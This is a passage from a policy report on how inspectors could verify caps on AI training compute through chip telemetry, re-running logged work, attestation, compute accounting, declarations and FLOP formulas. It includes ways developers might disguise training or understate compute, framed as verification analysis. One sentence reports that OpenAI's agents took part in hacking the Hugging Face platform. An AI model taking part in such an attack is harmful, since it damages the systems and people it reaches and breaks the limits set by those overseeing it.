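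Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder use of the same difference. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything outside the group. The outside link would be fast enough for text but too slow for ordinary large-scale training. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The slow link makes a big synchronised run impractical, but the authority can't use it to measure how much computation each chip performed.

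### Operator logs and chip readings

Data centre operators already record which jobs ran on which chips. A treaty could require fuller logs that include the training code, the data, saved copies of the model and the utilization achieved. Of the six kinds of evidence, only these logs could cover every item in the ledger, including what each job was for. But operators produce the logs themselves, and auditing them is not the same as confirming them with independent measurements.

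Sensors built into the chips automatically record temperature, power draw, memory use and similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine such readings, taken once a second, to recognise training. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop card to data-centre hardware. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

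Five rounds of inventing disguises and improving the classifier in response produced 20 families of disguised training. When tested on a family it had not encountered, the classifier recognised 92 percent of the runs on average, but only 43 percent in the hardest case. It did best on training spread across several chips, which is encouraging because a run large enough to break a cap would use thousands of them.

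False alarms are a bigger problem than the classifier's reported accuracy suggests. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. If inspectors tested 20,000 chips once each and all of them were serving customers, the inspectors would have around 600 false alarms to investigate. They could reduce false alarms by combining readings over time and across chips, or by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, though a stricter standard would also miss more disguised training.

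Above all, the readings pass through software the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware protections prevent the operator from altering or replacing the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the protected circuits and firmware needed for this do not yet exist. Telemetry could help a cloud company monitor its tenants today, but a state checking a rival's chips should not rely on it.

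### Re-running samples of declared work

An inspector can also test a log by repeating some of the work it records. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between copies. The inspector picks a stretch at random, loads the copy saved at its start, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the copy saved at its end. If the two roughly match, the declared work probably took place, and the inspector also learns how much computation it needed. The inspector can check inference the same way, by running the declared model on a recorded request and comparing the answers.

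Sampling keeps this practical. Repeating 1 percent of the invented project's pre-training would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than two days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. If 5 percent of the stretches in a log are false and every check works perfectly, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are false, reaching the same chance takes about 300 checks, so small violations take more work to find than large ones.

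The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match when they re-run logged training. Baker and colleagues add that a developer may be able to fabricate a log of training that never happened, and reliably detecting such logs remains an open problem. Re-running also can't reveal work that the log leaves out.

The hardest requirement is a secure place to do the inspection. The inspector needs the developer's model, data and code, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or state has. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that both sides would guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines so that it can trust the results. The inspected side would control everything that leaves the room, and even block radio signals, so that little beyond a verdict gets out. Scher and Thiergart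 call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues still list building it as an open challenge.

### On-chip attestation

The most detailed evidence would come from the AI chips themselves. With on-chip attestation, a chip issues a cryptographically signed record of what it did, such as training a certain model with certain code on certain data. *Secure boot*, which allows only approved system software to start, would stop the operator from turning off this record-keeping. *Confidential computing* would let inspectors test the records without seeing the developer's secrets. If all of this worked, inspectors could add up FLOP from the records instead of inferring the total from evidence outside the chips.

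Some of the technology for verifying training compute already exists. Several chip designers offer some form of confidential computing, and a limited version of signed training records is available as open-source software. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's features would withstand an attack by a state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Software updates cannot repair most hardware flaws, and Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

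Placing a separate secure processor next to each chip might be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that such processors issue "receipts" showing what data went into a computation and how the chips processed it. The report lists an unsolved problem that is central to defining training compute, which is that extra computation can enter a project through its training data. For example, a correct receipt for training a student model could omit the computation a teacher model used to produce the training data.

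### Matching the evidence to the ledger

The table below matches this evidence to the items in the invented project. It assumes that the methods under development will eventually work on large clusters, which nobody has yet shown.

| Item (10^24 FLOP) | Trace while the work runs | What inspectors could confirm | What would rest on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (6) | Regular beat in the power draw, heavy traffic between chips | That the run took place and, by re-running samples, its size | Little |
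| Fine-tuning (0.06) | Like pre-training, but brief and on fewer chips | The work itself, with sensors close to the chips | Whether the log includes every short job |
| Reinforcement-learning updates (0.6) | Repeated parameter updates | The work and its size, from saved copies of the model | Little, if the copies are complete |
| Rollouts (1) | Like serving customers | That a model produced the outputs | Which outputs the model learned from |
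| Synthetic-data generation (4) | Like serving customers | That a model produced the text | Whether anyone trained on the text |
| Discarded experiments (3) | Like other training | That training took place | Which model benefited |
| Training the teacher (36) | None now, because the work predates monitoring | Samples, if the developer kept its saved copies | Nearly everything else |

Sensor readings from generating synthetic data or rollouts look like those from serving customers, because only the later use of the output differs. In the invented project, the student's parameter updates and the discarded experiments all look like training and total 9.66 units, within the example's cap of 10. The remaining 5 units of the student's development are rollouts and synthetic data. Whether the project is legal under a broad rule therefore depends on those 5 units, which sensors are least able to identify.

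Better sensors would not remove this difficulty. They could in principle measure the amount of computation as it happens, but its purpose may still be undecided when the chips finish. A company might answer a million customer questions in March, store the answers, and decide in October to train a new model on them. No measurement in March could have shown that this work would count as training compute, because the company had not yet decided to train on the answers.

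Inspectors can instead work backwards from the training run. With the access to training data that MIRI's draft treaty provides, they could ask where each part of the data came from. If the developer's chips had issued signed records when they generated the text, inspectors could match the text to those records. This would work for text from monitored chips with complete records, but there may be no matching record for text that the developer bought, downloaded or edited heavily.

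Engineers usually know whether a job served customers or contributed to the next model, so they can give inspectors evidence of its purpose that machines can't. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers as relatively simple methods with good precedents. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. How well these methods work depends on how many of the staff are loyal to the project and how well they lie. The methods may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know what a job is for.

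*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference can be told apart today only because their computational patterns differ, and that these patterns may converge. If they do, the classifiers described above would lose accuracy on all the items in the table, including those that are now easy to recognise.

### Accounting by subtraction

Inspectors don't need to identify every calculation to rule out a large violation. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator registers what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of the register as they can. The operator then shows that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues call the general approach compute accounting and suggest several warning signs of undeclared work, such as declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should have or chips that drew more power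 than the jobs required.

Suppose inspectors monitor a data centre with 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Based on the inventory, the total is 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors confirm what the chips did in 95 percent of those hours, by re-running samples of declared work and watching for departures from it, 2.16 million chip-hours remain unverified. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips working unobserved for the whole period, which could perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilization.

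Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the remainder is too small for a violation, so the inspectors can stop there. Under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24, it is large enough for a run three times the legal size. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to shrink the remainder to about 1.6 percent. A strict cap therefore requires much more precise verification than a loose one, even if both use the same definition of training compute.

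This calculation may understate the remainder, because nobody knows the utilization of the unverified chips. A cautious inspector should assume they ran as fast as they could. At peak 16-bit speed, the remainder rises to about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still within the larger cap. At 8-bit precision, which is about twice as fast, it reaches 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds both caps.

The remainder also accumulates. At 40 percent utilization, the unverified 5 percent of this data centre would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 290 days. The unverified shares of four such data centres would together pass it within 90 days. A remainder that is safe for one data centre over 90 days may be unsafe for a whole country over a year, so the authority has to set its tolerance for all the chips that could contribute to one model and for as long as a project might last.

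Confirming even 95 percent of a data centre's work would be an achievement. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an undated post on verifying inference, sets the goal of having inspectors account for more than 95 percent of computation, but its author knew of no prototype that had done so. A later note in the post predicts that prototypes of some of the necessary methods will appear within months.

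Power meters alone would fall far short of that. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work a perfect meter could fail to rule out. The energy used per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. Across their tests on an NVIDIA A100, an older chip, the most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. The same energy reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

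Their formula combines two limits. Undeclared work has to fit within the energy that the inspectors cannot attribute, and within the time that declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. If inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the largest undeclared amount, as a fraction of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, is the smaller of these two quantities:

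- energy limit: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
- time limit: 2 × (1 − h)

A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and an undeclared one uses at least 0.51. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it isn't calculating. The time limit includes a factor of 2 because undeclared work at 8-bit precision could run twice as fast. As h rises, the energy limit grows and the time limit shrinks. They meet when h is about 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, inspectors cannot use the meter to rule out undeclared work equal to 116 percent of everything the chip could have done at 16-bit precision.

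That figure is an upper bound, and a real cheat might not reach it. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues fitted in undeclared work worth 41 percent of capacity without raising the energy total above an honest level. Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware lowers the bound to 34 percent, but only if inspectors can observe the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method yet allows. If they can also assume that the undeclared work resembles real AI calculations and that the chip never cooled down, the bound falls to 5.9 percent.

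The 5.9 percent is a share of peak capacity, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 percent of chip-hours in the example. For 20,000 H100s over 90 days, it would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the remainder at 40 percent utilization. This estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and offer no version of the formula for a whole facility. Still, it suggests that even if every assumption were favourable, inspectors using only a power meter could barely verify a cap of 10^25 FLOP and could not verify one of 10^24. They would need other evidence as well.

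Subtraction also fails to account for what the inference is for. Suppose the 20,000 chips mostly serve customers, but the invented developer also uses them for its 5 units of rollouts and synthetic data. At 40 percent utilization, those 5 units take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of the total. The inspectors might correctly confirm all of this work as inference and subtract it, although a broad rule would count it toward the cap. Subtraction therefore works better for a rule that counts only parameter updates than for one that also counts generated data. Under the broader rule, the inspectors would have to treat inference as unverified until they knew where its output went, so most of the computation in a data centre that mainly serves customers would remain unverified until then.

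Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar remainder. The approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was the starting point for Baker and colleagues' four questions. The IAEA compares the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records with the amount found by measurement, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Measurements are never exact, so the difference is rarely zero, even if nobody has diverted any material. The IAEA judges it partly against a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough to make a bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A large data centre under a strict cap poses the same problem, because a small percentage error in a very large total can exceed the amount that matters.

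Nuclear inspectors have one advantage in this comparison, which is that missing plutonium still exists, so they can measure the stock again or search for it. If nobody recorded what a chip was doing during a past hour, inspectors may not be able to find out later. An authority that finds too large a remainder would therefore need other steps. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive monitoring or a temporary pause of the cluster.

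## Counting an item by declaration

Where sensors can't show whether generated text will become training data, a drafter can require the developer to declare what the work was for and how much computation it took. The authority then accepts the declaration unless other evidence contradicts it. A comprehensive count would depend heavily on declarations to count rollouts, synthetic data and discarded experiments.

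### What a declared entry contains

Casper and colleagues, who want to count nearly all the computation behind a model, propose an itemised report instead of a single total. For each activity, the developer states the purpose, shows how it calculated the computation and justifies any estimates. An auditor can then dispute one line without reopening the rest. A false report is also harder to sustain than a false total, because the developer has to keep many details consistent.

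A cap calls for two further things, because a developer may lose a model over one line. Someone has to sign the entry, and the developer has to keep the records behind it. For the invented project's synthetic data, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the invented developer would declare |
|---|---|
| Activity | The teacher model wrote training text |
| Purpose | Pre-training data for the student |
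| Calculation | 2.8 million H100 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Justification of estimates | Utilization measured on a sample of the jobs |
| Supporting records | Job logs, the text itself, counts of tokens produced |
| Signatures | The engineer who ran the jobs and a senior executive |

The calculation needs as much scrutiny as the chip-hours. If the developer reports the 2.8 million chip-hours correctly but claims 20 percent utilization, the entry falls from 4 units to 2. Under a rule that counts rollouts and synthetic data, but not experiments or the teacher's training, the project's total then falls from 11.66 to 9.66, which is within the example's cap of 10, even though every chip-hour is still in the log. An auditor could catch the understatement by recalculating the computation from the teacher's size and the number of tokens it produced, so the entry should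 include both.

It also matters who signs the declaration. The engineer who ran the jobs knows what happened but may find it hard to refuse an order. An executive can refuse but knows only what the staff report. A sensible rule would have engineers sign for the jobs they ran and an executive sign that no job is missing. The executive's promise is more important, since an auditor can't examine an entry that nobody made.

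If an entry turns out to be false, the authority has to decide whether it was a mistake or a lie. It could require a correction and recalculate the total in either case, and for a lie it could also impose fines, prosecute the signatories and forbid the use of the model. Missing entries need a rule too, or a developer with poor records will do better than one with good records. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an American export control rule issued in November 2026 on renting AI chips to Chinese companies abroad treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. An authority enforcing a compute cap could follow this precedent and assume the worst about an item until the developer accounts for it.

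### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed current design for such declarations, which Lifland calls verified compute allocation disclosures, applies to whole companies. An AI company regularly reports how it divides its compute between uses such as AI research and development, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors verify the report. Lifland would like companies to publish the results but regards only the verification as essential. He argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development needs something like this, even a rule that the authority must approve large training runs, because a company could otherwise break the rule using chips that nobody has accounted for. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

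*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for counting compute by declaration. Each company keeps a database of all the compute it uses, in chip-hours, with the chip type and time of each job. For a research job, the company also records the owner, code and datasets, and links the job to any AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents that the job started. The paper's illustration includes a research job of 96,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, with the name of the training script.

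For inference, the company logs which model ran, how many tokens it processed and which user or access key made the request. It also keeps a transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data. A column in the log headed "Feeds into training?" records whether the inference contributes to training, which sensors cannot detect. The invented developer would log its synthetic data as internal inference and tick this column. It would leave the column blank for the same amount of inference done for customers, unless it later trained on the answers.

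In that case it would have to correct the figures it had already published. A cap could avoid this by requiring another declaration when training begins. The developer would list the source of each part of the training data and cite the log entries for any model-written text. Auditors could then check the link from both the log and the training declaration.

The company then uses AI classifiers and people to sort the logged work into capabilities and non-capabilities compute. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities compute if it makes AI any more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments, data generation, data filtering, training and the internal inference that supports any of these, so all seven items in the invented project's ledger would qualify. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. They think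 the exact boundary isn't that important, as long as a company can't make large gains in capability with compute it has classified as non-capabilities.

In their example of a finished disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 2 percent to customer requests that feed back into capabilities, so 66 percent counts as capabilities compute. Serving other customers takes 19 percent, classifiers that look for misuse take 4 percent, other research takes 4 percent and the remaining 7 percent is idle. Idle compute includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

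The company might publish these figures every two weeks, together with its method, its conversion rates between chip types, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would also have it describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute in that category belonged elsewhere, a sample of 30 would include at least one misfiled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be about 45 percent for one disclosure and 84 percent over three. A reader would still have to recognise the misfiled project from the company's own description.

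AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid part of the sorting problem. A company would publish the code and results of any work it wanted to count as safety research, with limited exceptions. Competitors could then use any capability advances that came out of it, so the company would have less reason to mislabel the work. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work instead of judging its purpose. This could work for research, but it suits synthetic data less well because a developer would rarely want to give competitors the training text for a commercial model.

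The company logs which model ran, but a per-model cap would also require a record of which model learned from the result. The authority would also need utilization figures, which the log lacks, to convert chip-hours into FLOP. The links between jobs would help auditors trace work to a particular model, although a general experiment might contribute to several. The scheme was designed to show how a company divides its compute, and a company could report that division correctly while assigning work to the wrong model.

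### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its compute allocation for general information has little to gain from cheating, but a slowdown would give it a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. They did not measure this figure in a working audit, so it deserves less confidence than the detection rates for power sensors, which came from experiments.

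Even if the estimate is right, an error of 6 percent may be too large for a cap. In the newsletter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider limiting capabilities work to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If the error is a share of the company's total compute and all of it favours the company, the company could be using 21 percent for capabilities work, 40 percent more than the limit. The policy would still slow a company that had been using 66 percent.

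A per-model cap leaves less room for error. The data centre with 20,000 H100s provides 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. An error of 6 percent is about 2.6 million chip-hours, enough for 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The invented project, at 11.66 units, would appear to comply if its ledger omitted 1.66 units, which is 1.2 million chip-hours, or 2.7 percent of the data centre's total. A false entry less than half the size of the estimated error would therefore be enough to hide the violation. A larger company would need to misreport an even smaller share of its compute.

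The quality of the audit also depends on who pays for it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied on credits paid for by OpenAI to investigate the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took part. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but an auditor who needs the audited company's money or models is in a weak position when the two disagree. Under a cap, the authority could collect a fee from every developer and choose the auditors itself.

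### What a false entry has to contradict

An auditor can catch a false declaration only if it conflicts with other evidence. Suppose the invented developer did 4 units of synthetic data work in the same data centre but declares only 1. It has to explain 2.1 million chip-hours some other way, because the chip inventory fixes the total number of chip-hours. If it says the chips were idle, their power draw will be too high. If it says they served customers, the customers' bills and usage records should fall short. If it reclassifies the work as safety research, it has to invent a project, and the staff who supposedly worked on it may deny that it existed.

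Each explanation requires a further false entry, ideally one that conflicts with records the developer doesn't control. But the discrepancy also has to be large enough to notice. The missing 2.1 million chip-hours are 4.9 percent of the data centre's total, so an auditor who can only estimate customers' chip-hours from their bills, give or take 10 percent, will not notice the gap.

A stock-market filing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much of this checking outsiders can do today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, and free access to Claude at most $640 million, or about 7 percent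 of the total. Customer billing could not confirm the free-access figure, because free users receive no invoices.

Cloud companies are the other party to many of these transactions, but the public can't compare the two parties' records. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them or earns through each, and it had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. An authority enforcing a cap would need the power to demand such records from both the developer and its suppliers.

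Financial accounts could be especially useful because they give a company a reason not to overstate the cost of serving customers. Investors like that cost to be low, since it implies a high profit margin, but a company under a cap would rather overstate it and understate its development work. According to figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept about 85 percent of its revenue after paying to serve customers. If it had reported $1 billion of its research spending as a cost of serving customers, that share would have dropped to about 79 percent. If the law required the same allocation in the financial accounts and the compute declaration, a company that lied about the split would have to show investors a lower margin. The accounts still would not show which model a given dollar of research had improved.

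### The teacher model, first trained in-house and then bought

Training the teacher in the invented project took 36 units of computation, or about 25 million H100 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, which is 11,700 chips running for 90 days. Suppose the developer trained it in-house and now declares only 10 units. The developer would have to explain away old job logs, cloud or electricity bills, saved copies of the model and the memories of the people who built it. Much of this evidence dates from before the cap, when the developer had no reason to falsify it. The authority should order developers to preserve such records as soon as it announces a cap, or they may innocently delete them.

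If the rule counts the whole teacher toward each student, even 10 units would put the project over the cap, so the developer would do better to deny that the student learned from the teacher. It would then have to explain where the text came from and what its chips were doing during the 2.8 million chip-hours it took to write the text.

If the developer had no teacher and instead bought the same text from an outside provider, the student would be identical, but the provider would hold the evidence.

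| Declared fact | Evidence if the developer ran the teacher | Evidence if it bought the text |
|---|---|---|
| The student learned from the teacher's text | Job logs, staff, the training data | Contract, payment, staff, the training data |
| Writing the text took 4 units | The developer's chip-hours | The provider's chip-hours |
| Training the teacher took 36 units | The developer's old logs, bills and saved copies | The provider's old logs, bills and saved copies |

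The developer's chip inventory no longer helps, because its own chips never did the work. If the developer leaves out the purchase, it can still truthfully account for every chip-hour in its data centre. Under a rule that counts everything except discarded experiments, the declared total falls from 47.66 to 7.66 and the project appears legal.

The provider can't correct this alone because, although it knows how much computation it sold, it may not know what the buyer did with the text. The buyer knows how it used the text but not how much computation went into producing it. In Dean and Larsen's log, the provider would enter the work as external inference and probably leave "Feeds into training?" blank, because it was not itself training on the text. Both companies could then report truthfully on their own chips, and the 4 units would appear in neither company's development total. Lifland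 recognises the general problem when he says that verifying a delay on the internal use of new models would include checking that a company isn't using other companies' public models for its own AI research.

One remedy is to require the buyer to declare each purchase of AI-generated text and the provider to declare the computation behind it, so that the authority can compare the two. This works if both companies answer to the same authority. If the provider is abroad and refuses to cooperate, the authority may have only the buyer's contract and payment, and would have to estimate the computation with a formula.

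AI Futures Project prefers that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their own customers. It suggests this for a rule that would reserve most of a company's compute for outside customers, but the ban would simplify a per-model cap too. A single invoice could prove a violation, and nobody would need to know how much computation the provider had used. The ban would also stop small developers from buying data they could not afford to generate, even if their models were far below the cap.

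### Whether declarations reward dishonesty

Critics of self-reporting object that it puts honest developers at a disadvantage, since a developer that under-reports its synthetic data can do a larger training run without appearing to exceed the cap. Stricter reporting rules may increase this disadvantage, because developers that obey them must declare more.

Regulators have sometimes stopped accepting declarations. The November 2026 export rule described by ChinaTalk also ended a form of self-certification that let foundries and packaging companies clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. Yet the same rule accepts monthly reports from exporters in place of licences for certain shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States, possibly because the American authorities can more easily investigate and punish those buyers.

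Supporters of declarations make a similar argument about AI companies. AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing and protecting potential whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if a government were willing to impose harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors with nearly the same access as privileged employees.

The penalty needed to deter lying depends on the chance of detection. Let G be the developer's gain from an undetected lie, p the chance that the authority detects it, and F the penalty. Assume that a developer who is caught also loses the gain. Lying then has an expected value of (1 − p) × G − p × F, which is negative only if F is greater than G × (1 − p) / p. The penalty has to exceed the gain if the authority catches half of all lies, and nine times the gain if it catches a tenth. For a model worth billions of dollars, a fine of that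 size might bankrupt the developer, which would know that a government might hesitate to impose it.

Whistleblowers make a false entry more likely to be discovered. Suppose that 50 employees know about one and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64 percent, so a penalty of 0.6 times the gain is enough to deter it. If only five know, the chance is below 10 percent and the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. These figures are probably too optimistic for large groups, because real employees don't decide independently and a loyal team may stay silent together. Even so, they suggest why an authority should care how many people have to know about each entry.

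Personal liability can deter the people who decide whether to lie, even if the company could easily afford the penalty. An executive who signs a false entry receives only part of the company's gain but may face prison or ruin. Dean and Larsen want companies to start by putting disclosures in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, then move them into a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Company officers and directors can already be personally liable under US securities law for material falsehoods in the registration statements they sign. Dean and Larsen also expect liability to encourage internal checks, because the chief executive and board will want to be sure they aren't signing something false.

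Dean and Larsen list remaining risks that limit this reply. Executives may lie anyway, staff may conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and figures may drift in a convenient direction without anyone explicitly lying. The last is probably the hardest to punish. An engineer choosing between two defensible utilization figures will tend to choose the one that keeps the project legal. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report include explicit denials of the practices that worry them most. A prosecutor can more easily prove that a specific denial was false than that a vague category was misleading.

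Much of the legal support for declarations is also still missing. After the November 2026 US elections, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* saw signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff might win very large majorities in Congress, but called the evidence less clear than for some other measures. Under a treaty, a government that wants its own developer to exceed the cap will not prosecute the people who signed the declaration, and it may accuse employees of treason if they report the violation. Liability and whistleblowers therefore strengthen declarations most when the government wants to know the truth.

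### Signs that declarations are failing

Some failures would be visible in the declarations. If many projects report totals just below the cap, developers may be adjusting their least verifiable entries to fit. An auditor could compare those entries with the ones that inspectors measure. It would be suspicious if the compute declared for synthetic data fell whenever measured pre-training compute rose, although a developer might really have generated less synthetic data to stay under the cap.

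Other warning signs would appear outside the ledger. Compute for serving customers might rise much faster than customers' usage, or the auditor's list of unresolved discrepancies might grow with each disclosure. A model might also be far more capable than experts would expect from its declared compute. This is weaker evidence, because better algorithms have the same effect and a developer could always claim to have found one, but it would still be a good reason to interview the staff and inspect the training data.

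The most serious failure might go undetected. If a developer buys text from a provider beyond the authority's reach, and few people know about it, a false declaration may match every record the auditor can see. The absence of discrepancies is therefore reassuring only for entries that an independent record could have contradicted. For each declared entry, the authority could note which record would show that it was false, and treat entries without such a record as unverified.

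## Estimating an item by formula

If a declared entry can't be checked against an independent record, the authority can calculate its own figure from quantities that are easier to establish. Developers already estimate the compute used in their own training runs this way. The formulas are short and fairly uncontroversial, but the result depends on who supplies the numbers and on what the authority assumes when one is missing.

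### The formulas

Three formulas cover nearly everything in the ledger:

- Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D
- Generating text: FLOP ≈ 2 × N × D
- Either kind of work, from the hardware: FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes. The 2 and the 6 are the numbers of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the product to a running total, which makes two operations. Generating text needs only the forward pass. Training also needs the backward pass, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

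For the invented model, 6 × 100 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the pre-training entry. Its teacher has 400 billion parameters and wrote 5 trillion tokens, so the synthetic-data entry is 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion, or 4 × 10^24. (D should also include the prompts the teacher read, which the example ignores.)

The hardware formula calculates compute from chip time, chip speed and utilization, without using details of the model. Generating the synthetic data took 2.8 million H100 chip-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. Multiplying that by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 40 percent gives 4 × 10^24 operations again.

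The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the training formula and the hardware formula for companies that need to know whether their models exceed the AI Act's thresholds. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend the same two formulas and use the generation formula for models that only produce outputs.

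When the inputs are right, the formulas are accurate enough for most purposes. The training formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent. But only about 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts. A developer that trained mostly on texts of over 100,000 tokens would need the detailed calculation. Estimates from the training formula and the hardware formula differ more, by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published information to use both.

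### Where the numbers come from

An inspector can confirm some inputs much more easily than others.

| Input | What an inspector could confirm | What comes from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The number at the site | Which of them worked on this item |
| Time | When a large training run took place | Hours spent on small or mixed jobs |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's figure | Which number format the chips used |
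| Utilization | A sample, by re-running logged work | The average for the whole job |
| Parameters | The size of a saved model | The size of a model run by someone else |
| Tokens trained on | The training data, and samples of the run | How often the model read each text |
| Tokens generated | Those still in the training data | Those the developer threw away |

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation because outsiders can check it at least roughly, and because chip counts and utilization are less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its dataset. But a chip total does not show what the operations were used for, and when several jobs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each job's utilization separately. The hardware formula also fails if the work ran on someone else's chips. It is therefore best for a whole cluster or training run, while a disputed item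 such as synthetic data usually needs the formula based on tokens.

Utilization is the least certain input in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 percent. The invented pre-training run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, and an inspector who had confirmed all of them could still get anything from 3 to 9 units, depending on the utilization assumed. The European Commission also had to assume a utilization when it estimated a small model's compute from its published chip-hours. It used 50 percent and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 percent, it would have got 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

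The number of tokens in a dataset can also mislead, because D counts a token each time the model processes it. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the formula gives roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who saw only the dataset and assumed a single pass would get a figure 164 times too small.

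For synthetic data, the largest uncertainty is usually how much text the developer discarded. Suppose the invented developer kept one in five of the tokens the teacher generated. The training data then contains 1 trillion synthetic tokens, and a formula that counts only those gives 0.8 units instead of 4. The teacher still used 4 units of compute, and the kept text is better because the developer could choose it from five times as much. The table compares this choice of input with some others. Its totals include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and rollouts, but not experiments or the teacher's training.

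| Input used for the synthetic data | Entry (10^24 FLOP) | Project total | Under a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 trillion tokens | 4 | 11.66 | Illegal |
| Only the 1 trillion tokens kept | 0.8 | 8.46 | Legal |
| 2.8 million chip-hours at 20 percent utilization | 2 | 9.66 | Legal |
| 2.8 million chip-hours at 60 percent utilization | 6 | 13.66 | Illegal |

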